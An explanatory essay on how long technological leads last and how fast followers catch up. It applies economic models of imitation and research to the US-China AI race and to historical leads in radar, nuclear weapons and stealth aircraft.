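# How long technological leads last, how fast followers catch up, and whether AI shortens the time

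## What a technological lead is and how to measure it

A technological lead is the advantage that a country or company holds while its version of a technology is better than anyone else's. Leads end, usually because a rival copies the technology, works it out independently or moves on to something better. How long this takes determines how much the leader gets for the money it spent. In 2014 Chuck Hagel, then US defense secretary, started a "third offset strategy" to restore the American edge in weapons. Early estimates put its cost at $18 billion or more over five years. In *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage*, a thesis for the US Air Force's School of Advanced Air and Space Studies, Brow (2017) asked how long such an advantage would last if the US regained it.

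Governments now ask the same question about artificial intelligence (AI). The question is more complicated for AI because countries compete in the technology and a follower might also use it to catch up, whether in AI or in something else.

People measure a technological lead in at least two ways, by time and by difference in performance. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, put the best American model 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026 and judged that the gap had "effectively closed." These findings don't conflict, although the first makes China look well behind and the second makes the race look level. A seven-month lead means that the United States had, seven months ago, roughly what China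 has now, while a 2.7 percent lead is the difference between two scores on one day. Converting one measure to the other requires knowing how fast the scores are rising, which neither figure includes.

### Gap, lag and catch-up time

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economics paper on whether rival powers could agree to pause AI development, distinguishes three measures of a lead. The *capability gap* is how much more the leader's technology can do than the follower's at the same date. The *calendar lag* is how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. *Catch-up time* is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped advancing. Epoch AI's seven-month figure is a calendar lag, and Stanford's 2.7 percent figure is a capability gap.

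The gap in quality between a leader and a follower can grow while the lag in time stays the same. In a hypothetical case, two countries build the same kind of machine, and engineers score its quality in points. The leader gains 10 points a year, and the follower reaches each score six months after the leader. Then the leader finds a better research method and gains 20 points a year. Six months later the follower adopts the method and doubles its pace too, by which time the gap has grown from 5 points to 10 and the lag is still six months.

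| Date | Leader | Follower | Capability gap | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months before the speed-up | 95 | 90 | 5 points | 6 months |
| Leader speeds up | 100 | 95 | 5 points | 6 months |
| Six months later (follower speeds up) | 110 | 100 | 10 points | 6 months |
| Twelve months later | 120 | 110 | 10 points | 6 months |

The follower stays six months behind throughout, but its machine goes from being 5 points worse than the leader's to being 10 points worse. If a difference of 8 points is enough to decide a contest between the two machines, the follower is safe at the start and in trouble at the end, a change that the calendar lag does not show.

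Something like this may have happened in AI. Epoch AI rates models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score per model. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the scores of frontier models, the most capable at a given date, rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. At those rates, a steady seven-month lag would have meant a gap of a little under 5 points in the earlier period and almost 9 in the later one.

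Converting between months and points is less exact in practice than this arithmetic suggests. Epoch AI reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 points since January 2026. At 15 points a year, four months should equal only 5 points. The difference is probably partly because the frontier advances in jumps. A new release can score far above the level that the follower will reach four months later, so the follower can be many points behind even when the lag in time is short.

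Catch-up time is the least familiar of the three measures, but it is the one that matters to a leader thinking of slowing down. If the follower in the invented case can keep gaining 10 points a year without the leader, it will close its 5-point gap in six months, the same as the calendar lag. But if much of its progress comes from imitating the leader, it will slow down once the leader stops, because less and less remains to imitate. In Gan's illustrative scenario, the follower starts six months behind and draws about four-fifths of its progress from the leader's knowledge, so it needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted.

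Catch-up time can also be shorter than the calendar lag. When Gan gives the follower as much computing power as the leader and keeps it six months behind, catch-up time falls from 12 months to 4.4, because the follower now has more computing power than the leader had at the same stage. Catch-up time can also shrink while the capability gap stays the same. If both sides stop improving their models but keep installing chips, a follower that broke the pause after two years would need only 5.7 months to catch up. These numbers come from scenario assumptions and don't describe any actual country, but they show that knowing one of the three measures isn't enough to work out the other two.

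### What the measures can bear

The capability gap is the hardest of the three to pin down, because it needs a scale on which a point always means the same amount. Stanford's 2.7 percent is a good example of the trouble. The scores come from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, and the leading American and Chinese models stood at 1,503 and 1,464. Arena's scores work like Elo ratings in chess, in which only the difference between two players carries information. The chance that player A beats player B is

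P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((S_B − S_A)/400)),

where S_A and S_B are their ratings. A difference of 39 points gives about 56 percent, so voters should prefer the American model's answer in roughly 56 of 100 comparisons. Add 1,000 to every rating and the forecast stays exactly as it was, but the "lead" drops from 2.7 percent to 1.6. The percentage depends on where the scale happens to start.

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026), an essay on the measurement of AI, makes the same complaint about the ECI, on which the model GPT-5 first scored 2.7 and now scores 150 because Epoch AI changed the scale. A percentage of an ECI score is therefore meaningless. Differences in points are better, though they too rest on an assumption. The index gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness α, and then looks for the values that best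 fit

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is the S-shaped logistic curve. With α set to 1, a rise from 27 to 50 percent on a benchmark counts as one unit of capability, and a rise from 50 to 88 percent counts as two. The choice of curve settles this, and other curves can fit the scores just as well. The essay also offers a deflationary reading of the 2024 speed-up. Many new benchmarks of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the time when models became good at those things, and these benchmarks separate models more finely than the older ones did. If that is right, some of the widening from 5 points to 9 happened in the measuring instrument. The essay regards its own evidence as far from conclusive.

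The calendar lag mostly avoids this problem. To measure it, we only need to know when the leader first had a model as good as the follower's current one. Stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change the lag as long as the models stay in the same order. Benchmarks are most dependable for ranking models, although *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, another essay on these scales, warns that even rankings can be shaky, because one model may solve more of the easier problems in a test and fewer of the hardest. In that case the follower has a different lag for each skill. Dates can also mislead, because outsiders usually see when a developer releases a model but not when it finished building it. If a leader holds a model back for three months, its lead can look up to three months shorter than it is.

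The calendar lag is fairly robust, but it doesn't show how much the follower loses from the delay. The capability gap does indicate this, but its units are partly a matter of convention. It is best to report both and, where possible, to list the tasks that the leader's system can do and the follower's can't.

### Knowledge, production and use

A follower can be behind in at least three ways. It can lack knowledge, the capacity to produce, or widespread use. Suppose one town bakes an excellent loaf and its neighbor is behind. The neighbor may not know the recipe, or it may know the recipe but have no suitable oven. It may also have both, but only one shop that sells the loaf to a handful of people. Each of these shortfalls can have its own lag.

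The country that invents a technology may not be the one that leads in using it, so dating a lead from the invention can credit the wrong country. Radar is an example. Brow recounts that the physics came from a German, Heinrich Hertz, in the 1880s, and that another German, Christian Hülsmeyer, demonstrated the first practical device in 1904. Germany also had the stronger science and industry at the start of the century, but Britain had the advantage in early-warning radar in 1940.

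In AI, followers often lack production capacity. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes many Chinese and open-model companies as "compute-poor": in 2025 the American developer Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese firms MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A developer short of computing power may know how to train a better model but be unable to do it. Chips with similar specifications may also be years apart in how easy they are to use. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Chinese AI chips are closing the gap in specifications, but the software around them is unstable and poorly documented, so developers prefer Western chips when they can get them.

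Economists and historians use several terms to describe how a technology spreads, which the example of the two towns can illustrate. *Diffusion* is the spread of a technology, or of the knowledge behind it, from those who have it to others, as when the new loaf or its recipe reaches the neighboring town. The *adoption lag* is the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a given country. If the neighboring town starts selling the loaf eight years after the first town invented it, the adoption lag is eight years. *Intensity of use* is how widely people use the technology once it has arrived, which in this example is the new loaf's share of the town's bread.

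*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), a study of 25 technologies in 139 countries, separates adoption lag from intensity of use by how each shifts a country's curve on a graph of use over time. A longer lag moves the curve to the right, and a lower intensity moves it down. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse*, a World Intellectual Property Organization paper, estimates an average adoption lag of 41 years over the last two centuries and finds that developing economies use technologies about half as intensively as advanced ones.

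Two more terms help explain why some followers are slower than others. *Tacit knowledge* is know-how that people learn by practice and find hard to write down. A recipe can give the weight of the flour, but a baker learns how the dough should feel by handling a lot of it. *Absorptive capacity* is a follower's ability to understand and use knowledge developed elsewhere. A trained baker can taste a loaf, read the recipe and make something close within a week, while someone who has never baked could fail for years with the same recipe. So a published or stolen design helps some followers more than others.

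### When a lead is over

A lead can end in several ways. A rival may copy the technology by buying an example and taking it apart, hiring the engineers or stealing the drawings. It may invent the same thing independently. It may develop a counter-technology, which reduces the leader's advantage without matching it. Brow's example is "anti-access/area-denial," the capabilities rivals developed in response to American stealth aircraft and precision-guided weapons. Or a rival may overtake the leader with a newer technology, as a company that never mastered photographic film could still lead in digital cameras.

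The length of a lead depends on which event we count as its end. For example, a country might field a new kind of aircraft, and a rival might build a radar that can track it after 12 years, fly its own prototype after 15, have a working squadron after 20 and match the leader's fleet after 30. Historians who agree on all these facts could still put the lead at 12, 15, 20 or 30 years.

Being overtaken may not mean that a leader has lost its lead. In one run of Gan's model, the leader keeps to a three-year pause while the follower secretly continues and overtakes it. The leader then restarts and, less than four months later, is still the first to build an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. It lost its lead if leading means being ahead at every moment, but not if it means reaching that milestone first.

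A lead also depends on who the follower is. Brow points out that an advantage over a terrorist group is easier to get and lasts longer than one over a rival with similar abilities. The United States developed stealth for use against the Soviet Union but then used it mostly against much weaker opponents, beginning with Iraq. Its long run of success against them is poor evidence of how it would have held up against the Soviet Union.

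### Two questions about AI

Whether AI shortens leads involves two questions. One is whether followers in AI catch up faster than followers did in earlier technologies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) addresses this question and disputes that the American lead is durable. It notes that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. It argues that these advantages have not produced a lasting capability gap because AI spreads so easily.

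The other question is whether AI helps followers catch up in other technologies, such as jet engines, chipmaking equipment or medicines. The answers to the two questions could differ. Chinese developers could match American ones in language models, but those models might still be of little help to an engineer whose turbine blades keep cracking. Or the models might supply much of the missing knowledge, but the follower might still have to wait years for factories. The two questions also require different evidence. Model scores and release dates are relevant to the race in AI, whereas for jet engines we would want to know whether people with AI tools reproduce difficult technology sooner than people without them. Even if they do, followers might not catch up sooner, because the leader's engineers can use the same tools. If AI doubles the pace on both sides, the follower may still be six months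 behind, with a gap in capability twice as wide, as in the table above.

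## How imitation and own research set the length of a lead

Followers advance by learning what the leader already knows and by doing their own research. How much they rely on each determines how far behind they stay and how long they would take to catch up if the leader stopped. Economists studied this process in whole economies for decades before anyone applied the idea to AI.

### The advantage of being behind

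Abramovitz (1986), in *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind*, explained why a backward country can grow faster than an advanced one. Suppose a leading country replaces a 20-year-old machine, which was the best available when installed, with the best one available now. It gains 20 years of technical progress. If a follower's 20-year-old machine was already ten years out of date when installed, the same replacement gains 30 years. The further behind the follower is, the more it gains from each replacement, so catch-up slows as the gap narrows.

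Many backward countries don't grow fast, and Abramovitz attributed this to a lack of "social capability." The term covers technical skill, for which years of education are a rough proxy, and institutions that can run and finance large enterprises. It is a national counterpart of absorptive capacity. Countries have the best prospects when they are "technologically backward but socially advanced." Abramovitz admitted that, with social capability, "no one knows just what it means or how to measure it." This is a real weakness, because any failure to catch up can be attributed afterwards to a lack of capability.

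The evidence came from output per hour worked in 16 industrial countries between 1870 and 1979. Countries that started lower grew faster, with a rank correlation of −0.97 between starting level and later growth, where −1 would mean the order was exactly reversed. The pattern was much weaker before the First World War and broke down between 1938 and 1950, when the average gap with the United States grew by 39 percent. It was strongest in the next 25 years, when followers had a large backlog of American methods to adopt, better-educated workers, and open markets and heavy investment that let them use both.

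The correlation of −0.97 probably overstates catch-up. All 16 countries had industrialized successfully by the end of the period, so the sample leaves out those that never caught up. Errors in the 1870 estimates also exaggerate the correlation, because underestimating a country's starting level overstates its growth. The followers mostly converged on one another, and on average they made no net gain on the United States in more than a century. Abramovitz explains this mainly by the technology of the period, which suited America because it favored large markets and used a lot of capital and natural resources. A European manufacturer could understand American methods and still have too few customers to use them profitably.

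### How a follower gets past the leader

A follower can catch up with the leader by buying its best machines, but it can't overtake the leader that way. Yet Britain overtook the Netherlands, and the United States overtook Britain. Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon (1993) argued in *Leapfrogging in International Competition* that a leader's success can itself cause it to be overtaken.

In their account, most technical progress is gradual and comes from practice, which favors the country that already does most of the work. Occasionally a new technology appears for which experience with the old one is of little use. At first it is less productive than the old technology in experienced hands, so the leader's firms have no reason to adopt it. The follower's firms have more reason to, because they have less experience to give up and pay lower wages.

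In an invented example, a British worker with long experience of the old method makes 10 rolls of cloth a week and earns $3, while an inexperienced American makes 2 rolls and earns $1. British cloth therefore costs 30 cents a roll and American cloth 50 cents, so Britain sells the cloth. Then someone invents a method with which a beginner in either country can make 5 rolls a week. Switching to it would double a British firm's cost to 60 cents a roll but cut an American firm's to 20 cents, and British firms could then compete only if British wages fell. The Americans now gain experience with the new method, and if it has more room for improvement than the old one, they eventually become more productive than the British.

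Each British firm in this example has good reason not to switch early. Brezis and colleagues assume that the experience one firm gains benefits the whole national industry, so an early switcher would bear the full cost but share the benefit with its competitors. Their historical example is the Dutch, who led in shipping, banking and trade in the 18th century and left cotton spinning to the poorer English. Dutch output per person was about 50 percent higher than Britain's in 1700, but Britain was ahead by 1820.

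Leapfrogging requires a large difference in wages and a new technology that looks poor to experienced producers but eventually proves much better. Experience with the old technology must also be of little use in the new one. Brezis and colleagues thought in 1993 that Japan might be overtaking the United States. It did not, so the theory explains how a leader can fall behind better than it predicts when one will. An AI developer could be overtaken in this way only if a new approach made its experience with current models nearly useless.

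### The gap as a balance

Gan leaves out wages and new kinds of technology and models only imitation and research. Let G be the capability gap and v the leader's speed in points per month. The follower gains a points per month from its own research, and diffusion closes a share δ (delta) of the gap each month. Then

change in G per month = v − a − δG.

The leader's progress widens the gap G by v, while the follower's research narrows it by a and imitation narrows it by δG. Imitation slows as the gap shrinks because the follower has less left to copy, so the equation includes Abramovitz's self-limiting process.

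Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, used a version of the diffusion term to describe how producers adopt the best available methods. They made δ depend on education, citing evidence that better-educated American farmers adopted new methods sooner. Their producers did no research of their own, so Gan's a is an addition to their model.

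Suppose that v is 1, a is 0.4 and δ is 0.1. With a gap of 2 points, the follower gains 0.4 from research and 0.2 from imitation, or 0.6 points a month against the leader's 1, and the gap widens. With a gap of 10 points the follower gains 1.4 a month and the gap narrows. Somewhere in between, both sides move at the same speed. Setting the change in G to zero gives

settled gap = (v − a)/δ,

which here is 0.6/0.1, or 6 points. If something disturbs the gap, it drifts back towards 6 and covers half the distance in about seven months.

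A leader that slows down keeps its lead as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. If the leader's speed v drops from 1 to 0.5, the gap shrinks and levels off at 1 point. If v drops to 0.3, the follower draws level after about 19 months and then overtakes the leader. Imitation narrows the gap faster, but the follower can overtake only through its own research, because once it draws level it has nothing left to copy.

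Now suppose that the leader stops completely when it is 6 points ahead. The follower begins by closing 1 point a month. When the gap is down to 3 points it closes 0.7 a month, and near the end barely more than 0.4. Solving the equation with v set to zero gives the gap after t months:

G(t) = (G + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ,

where G on the right is the gap at the moment the leader stops. This reaches zero when t equals

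catch-up time = ln(1 + δG/a)/δ.

With the numbers above, that is ln(2.5)/0.1, or 9.2 months.

The calendar lag in the same example is only 6 months, since the leader gains 1 point a month. Catch-up takes longer because the leader covered those 6 points at a steady pace, while the follower has to cover them at a falling one. Dividing the settled gap by the leader's speed gives a general formula:

settled calendar lag = (1 − a/v)/δ.

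This formula is a calculation from Gan's model and does not appear in the paper.

### What faster research does to the lag

The two research speeds appear in the formula for the lag only as a ratio, so doubling both leaves the lag unchanged. The table applies the formulas to this change and three others, starting from the same example.

| Change | Settled gap | Settled calendar lag | Catch-up time |
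|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 points | 6 months | 9.2 months |
| Leader's speed and follower's own research double | 12 points | 6 months | 9.2 months |
| Both of these and diffusion double | 6 points | 3 months | 4.6 months |
| Only diffusion doubles | 3 points | 3 months | 4.6 months |
| Only the leader's speed doubles | 16 points | 8 months | 16.1 months |

As with the two machine-building countries earlier, faster research on both sides widens the gap but not the lag. If research and copying both become twice as fast, the gap stays at 6 points and the lag halves. AI thus shortens the lag if it speeds up copying or raises the follower's own research relative to the leader's. Doubling the follower's research alone would cut the gap to 2 points and the lag to 2 months. If only the leader gets better research tools, the lag grows.

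Nelson and Phelps had a simpler model in which education alone determined the delay between a new technique and its adoption. In that model, faster progress widens the gap but does not change the delay. They thought this unrealistic because the delay should depend on how profitable the unused techniques are. The same objection applies to holding δ constant while research doubles, because a follower with twice as much to gain from copying may put more effort into it.

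The lag can also mislead while the gap is still settling. Suppose that research on both sides doubles overnight. For the next four months, the follower covers ground that the leader covered at the old pace, and covers it faster than the leader did. The lag falls from six months to about four, even though the gap grows from 6 points to 8. Someone who measured only the lag would report that the follower was catching up. After that, the follower reaches ground that the leader covered at the new pace, and the lag climbs back towards six months.

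A constant δ also implies, less plausibly, that the settled lag can never exceed 1/δ (ten months in the example) however fast the leader becomes, because a wider gap always gives the follower more to copy. *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (Benhabib and Spiegel, 2002) compared this assumption with one in which diffusion weakens when the follower is very far behind. In that version, a country with too little education may fall further and further behind without the lag ever settling.

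Their data on productivity in 84 countries from 1960 to 1995 favored weakening diffusion. They estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to gain on the United States. Of the 27 countries below that level, 22 fell further behind. They acknowledge that this is not an independent test, because the threshold came from the same data, but the result agrees with Abramovitz's point about social capability. A constant δ may be a fair approximation for a follower with experienced AI developers a few months behind the leader, but it is a poor one for a country with hardly any such developers.

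Abramovitz also pointed out that knowledge starts to flow both ways as gaps narrow, because a follower may move ahead in some branches and the old leader can then borrow from it. Gan's model does not include this borrowing by the leader. The simple equation also holds v constant, which excludes a lead that helps the leader get further ahead.

### Numbers for AI

To apply the model to AI, Gan lets research speed up as computing power grows and as better models help with it. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time in Gan's scenario are judgments by the AI Futures Project, taken from *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), its proposals for regulating American AI development. The paper estimated that the American lead over China was about four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The group's reason was that much of China's progress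 comes from American algorithms and from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one.

Once these two numbers are in place, the model implies how much the follower imitates. If u is the ratio of imitation to own research at the moment the leader stops, or δG/a, then

catch-up time / calendar lag = (1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u.

If the catch-up time is twice the lag, u must be about 3.9, so imitation supplies 80 percent of the follower's progress. In the fuller model, imitation's share starts at 81 percent, and diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month. The follower's own research runs at 13 percent of the leader's full-speed pace at the same level and date.

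Nobody has measured that 81 percent, and it depends heavily on the lag. With catch-up time held at 12 months, the simple formula gives 94 percent for a four-month lag, 58 percent for an eight-month lag, and about 70 percent for seven months, which is Epoch AI's average for Chinese models. The 12-month catch-up time is harder to check than the lag, because outsiders can estimate a lag from release dates but could observe a catch-up time only if the leader stopped.

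How quickly a follower would catch a leader that paused depends heavily on how much of the follower's progress comes from imitation. Gan keeps the follower six months behind and shifts its progress from imitation to its own research. Catch-up time falls from 12 months when imitation supplies 81 percent of progress to 7.6 months at 41 percent and 6 months with no imitation. The 4.4 months given earlier for a follower with equal computing power also assumes no imitation. Two followers with the same calendar lag can therefore differ almost threefold in how long they would need to catch a leader that stopped.

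A leader can try to lengthen the catch-up time by limiting the follower's computing power, which slows the follower's own research, or by guarding algorithms and models, which slows diffusion. When catch-up time is twice the lag, a small percentage cut to either own research or diffusion adds the same amount of time, about 0.6 months for a 10 percent cut. In the fuller model, slowing the follower's own research by a quarter adds 1.5 months, and halving diffusion adds 2.9. Gan does not estimate what either cut would cost or whether a government could achieve it.

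Gan's numbers also imply that a leader could slow down drastically and stay ahead, because the follower's own research is so slow. At full speed, the leader puts half of its computing power into research on more capable models, but it could cut that share to about 0.86 percent. This result depends heavily on the 81 percent figure. If the follower had kept its six-month lag through its own research alone, the leader would need to use about 25 percent, by the same formula.

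## How long leads in weapons have lasted between rival states

Weapons are a good place to look for real leads between countries because rival states work hard to match each other's arms, and a test explosion or first use in battle has a known date. Brow compared three twentieth-century leads and found that they lasted from about nine months to nearly twenty years.

He looked for the reasons in four variables. Political context covers the rivalries that made a country want the technology. Capacity covers its scientists, industry and resources. Security is its success at keeping secrets. Systemic integration means making the new device part of how the armed forces work, along with the organization and strategy it needs.

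| | Early-warning radar | Atomic bomb | Stealth aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader and follower | Britain over Germany | United States over Soviet Union | United States over all rivals |
| Start and end | Battle of Britain, 1940 | 1945 to 1949 | Mid-1980s to 2002 |
| Length | About nine months | About four years | Nearly twenty years |
| Political context | Several great powers; Britain feared bombing | Two superpowers, each watching the other | Two superpowers, then only one |
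| Capacity | Germany stronger | United States much stronger | Rough parity until the Soviet collapse |
| Secrecy | Tight on both sides | Spies got through | Very tight until 1988 |
| Integration | Decisive for Britain | Less important | Decisive, together with precision-guided bombs |

Capacity is a poor guide to who led. Brow measured it with an index that combines a country's shares of the world's soldiers, military spending, iron and steel, energy use, population and city dwellers. The leader had the lower score both in 1940, when Britain scored 9 percent and Germany 17, and in the 1980s, when the United States scored 12 to 13 percent and the Soviet Union 16 to 17. The index counts steel and people, which help little in designing radar or aircraft. Brow treats capacity as something a state needs before it can compete at all.

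### Radar

Germany had better radar sets than Britain when the Second World War began. Its Freya radar, ready by 1938, used shorter wavelengths than Britain's Chain Home network and was more accurate. Britain's advantage came from the Dowding system, in which radar stations reported approaching bombers to a central command that sent up fighters only when there were bombers to intercept. German units relied on their own radars and had no central control.

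Britain's fear of bombing explains much of the difference. German aircraft had bombed London in the First World War, so from 1935 British scientists and officers concentrated on preventing a repeat. German commanders planned quick offensives and took little interest in defensive equipment. They also underrated British radar. German listeners picked up Chain Home's signals, but General Wolfgang Martini could not believe that anyone would run a radar on a wavelength of 12 meters. A Luftwaffe intelligence survey of British air power in July 1940 left radar out.

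Britain's lead ended when Allied bombing forced Germany to organize its radars for air defense. Germany already had the equipment, which is probably why it caught up so fast. But the figure of nine months is imprecise. Brow equates the advantage with the Battle of Britain, which historians usually date from July to October 1940, and he does not say when German air defense became as good as Britain's. According to a history he quotes, Britain had gained a technological lead by 1941, about when his nine-month period ends.

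### The atomic bomb

The United States exploded the first atomic bomb on July 16, 1945. The Soviet Union exploded its own in August 1949, four years and one month later. Brow counts the American lead as ending then because, in his view, a country that can retaliate against a nuclear attack has removed its rival's advantage. The Soviet Union still had far fewer weapons, with 354 strategic warheads in 1960 compared with 3,127 for the United States.

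Soviet scientists in 1945 could build on earlier work, which the historian David Holloway describes in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). By 1941 two physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, had calculated that a bomb would need only about 10 kilograms of fissile material, which can sustain a chain reaction. That October a spy sent Moscow a secret British report that also concluded a bomb was possible. Nobody acted on it, because the German army was approaching the city and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap.

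Stalin approved a small atomic project in September 1942 and kept it small. *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov 2000) describes it as still "in the cradle" in 1945, with fewer than 100 people at its main laboratory.

The most useful spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team that joined the American project. He moved to Los Alamos, the project's bomb laboratory, in August 1944. There he learned that plutonium atoms sometimes split spontaneously, which can set a bomb off too early. Soviet scientists had no plutonium to test, so this was new to them. Fuchs also described the implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it detonates. According to *The Soviet Program Takes Root*, on the website Atomic Archive, Beria received a detailed plan of this bomb in October 1945.

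The first Soviet bomb followed that design, yet it took almost four more years because the Soviet Union lacked both uranium and the plants to process it. In August 1945 it didn't know where its uranium would come from, and prospectors found large deposits in eastern Germany only in 1946. The first experimental reactor started that December, and technical trouble later shut the first plutonium-producing reactor for a year. Uranium enrichment went even worse and yielded no bomb-grade material until 1951. By then more than 600,000 people were working on the project, about half of them looking for uranium or mining it. Igor Kurchatov, its scientific head, had originally promised a bomb for 1947, so the first test came two years late, though still earlier than American intelligence expected.

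Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, estimated in November 1950 that spying had saved the Soviet Union one to two years, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. The museum's profile *Klaus Fuchs* gives the same range, and History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a recent estimate of six months to two years. On these figures, the American monopoly would have lasted four and a half to six years without the spying, which shortened it by between a tenth and a third.

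These are guesses about what would have happened without Fuchs. They also credit him alone with time that other spies helped save. *Oscar Seborer*, a paper from Los Alamos, notes that Theodore Hall and David Greenglass spied at the laboratory too. Some historians think the help was greater. In the museum's *Manhattan Project Spies*, John Earl Haynes says that the Soviet project needed only "a fraction of the time" that the American one did. This is hard to reconcile with the dates. President Roosevelt told his advisers to explore a bomb in October 1941, three years and nine months before the American test. Stalin ordered a crash program on August 20, 1945, and it took four years. The Soviet Union was in ruins, so it might have taken much longer without the stolen design, but even with the design it took about as long as the United States.

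Stolen information also needed checking. Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues where it came from, so he suggested promising ideas in meetings and seminars, and the physicists then researched them themselves, as the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) recounts. According to History Today, the scientists later said that the intelligence had helped them avoid false trails but left them many questions to solve.

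Materials could save as much time as secrets. In 1945 a Soviet team found 100 tons of uranium oxide in a German town, and Kurchatov estimated that this saved a year in building the first Soviet reactor. The time saved by materials and by secrets can't simply be added together, because a finished bomb design is useless until there is plutonium to put in it.

British scientists had worked openly at Los Alamos, and Fuchs returned to Britain to head the physics department at its atomic research laboratory. Britain therefore began with much of the knowledge that Soviet spies had stolen, but it did not test a bomb until October 1952, three years after the Soviet Union. The most likely explanation is that Stalin put far more people and money into his bomb program.

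Hiroshima prompted Stalin to order a crash program to build the bomb, exactly two weeks after the attack. Spies had told Moscow in 1941 that a bomb was feasible, but that had led only to a laboratory project. As late as May 1945, Kurchatov and Beria were asking for only about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Horowitz, a political scientist whose work Brow uses, calls an event like Hiroshima a "demonstration point," after which everyone knows that the weapon can be built. Using the bomb would have revealed this even if the United States had caught every spy at Los Alamos.

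### The hydrogen bomb and the later nuclear states

The United States led the Soviet Union in true thermonuclear weapons by three years, from the first American test of a two-stage bomb in November 1952 to the first Soviet one in November 1955. Brow reports a lead of only about nine months, counting to the Soviet test of August 1953, but that test used a different design. In a two-stage bomb, the energy of an atomic bomb compresses and ignites a separate charge of fusion fuel, and adding fuel can make the bomb more powerful. The American device yielded about 10 megatons. The Soviet device of 1953, the "layer cake," put layers of fusion fuel in a single bomb. It yielded about 400 kilotons and could not be scaled up in the same way.

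| Country | First atomic test | Years after US | First two-stage thermonuclear test | Years after US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | – | 1952 | – |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 4 | 1955 (not the 1953 "layer cake") | 3 |
| Britain | 1952 | 7 | 1957 | 5 |
| France | 1960 | 15 | 1968 | 16 |
| China | 1964 | 19 | 1967 | 15 |

India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. The order in which followers catch up can change even between closely related weapons. China tested an atomic bomb four years after France but had a thermonuclear bomb a year before it, although France was much richer.

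The Soviet hydrogen bomb probably owed less to espionage than Brow suggests. Brow takes its quick development as a sign that espionage shortened the American lead. Fuchs passed on information about an early American design in 1948, but Holloway finds no evidence that intelligence contributed to the Soviet "layer cake" design, which was Andrei Sakharov's idea. Holloway also thinks Sakharov and Zeldovich worked out the two-stage design for themselves. A letter from the project's leaders to the Soviet leadership in November 1955 supports this. They wrote that they did not know whether the Americans had thought of the same principle, though they suspected so from the size of the American explosions.

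The timing of the Soviet decision nevertheless depended on the Americans. In the summer of 1949 Soviet physicists recommended going ahead with a hydrogen bomb, but Beria did nothing. In early 1950 newspapers carried President Truman's announcement that the United States would build one, and before the end of February Stalin had signed the orders to build a Soviet one. The announcement was enough to prompt his decision, without any demonstration of a weapon.

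### Stealth

Stealth aircraft are hard for radar to detect. The distance at which radar can detect an aircraft depends on the fourth root of how strongly the aircraft reflects its signal. Halving the reflection shortens that distance by only about a sixth, and cutting the distance to a tenth requires a reflection 10,000 times weaker. Most aircraft designers in the early 1970s concluded that the effort was not worth it. Engineers at the American company Lockheed then found that an aircraft made of flat, angled surfaces could achieve reductions on this scale. They used work by the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev, which American intelligence had translated in 1971.

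The Soviet Union had published some of the essential theory behind stealth aircraft, and Alan Brown, one of the designers of the American F-117, thinks it also had the industry to build one. It chose to invest in air defenses instead, and American secrecy gave it little reason to reconsider. Lockheed won the contract for a prototype in April 1976, and the government soon classified even the program's existence. It did not reveal the F-117, its stealth fighter, until November 1988. Brown explained that secrecy was also meant "to deny an adversary the knowledge that a problem has been solved." The Soviet Union could therefore go on believing for twelve years that stealth was a waste of money, whereas it had known since Hiroshima that an atomic bomb would work.

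Secrecy covered only the first few years of the period that Brow counts. In the Gulf War of 1991, F-117s flew 2 percent of the attack missions and struck nearly 40 percent of the strategic targets, and other governments took notice. But the Soviet Union, the only rival able to respond quickly, collapsed that same year. Russia's score on Brow's index of national power had fallen to 3 percent by 2007, and China began work on a stealth fighter only in the early 2000s. Much of the twenty years was therefore the time it took for a serious competitor to appear.

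Brow judges that counter-measures ended the advantage. China and Russia built layered defenses and weapons meant to keep American forces out of a region or away from its bases, which makes stealth aircraft less decisive. He dates the end to 2002, when the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, an American think tank, published its first papers on these strategies. That date reflects American concern about the defenses, which may have become effective earlier or later. He does not count the F-117 that Serbian forces shot down in 1999, because the aircraft had been flying the same routes for days.

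The length of the lead changes a great deal if other dates are chosen. It is 11 years if counted from the Gulf War, when stealth aircraft first faced serious air defenses. It is much longer if the lead ends only when rivals have their own stealth aircraft. Russia began work on its T-50 stealth fighter in 2002 and still had not put it into service when Brow wrote in 2017, more than 30 years after his starting point. This fits political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli's argument that modern weapons are very hard to copy.

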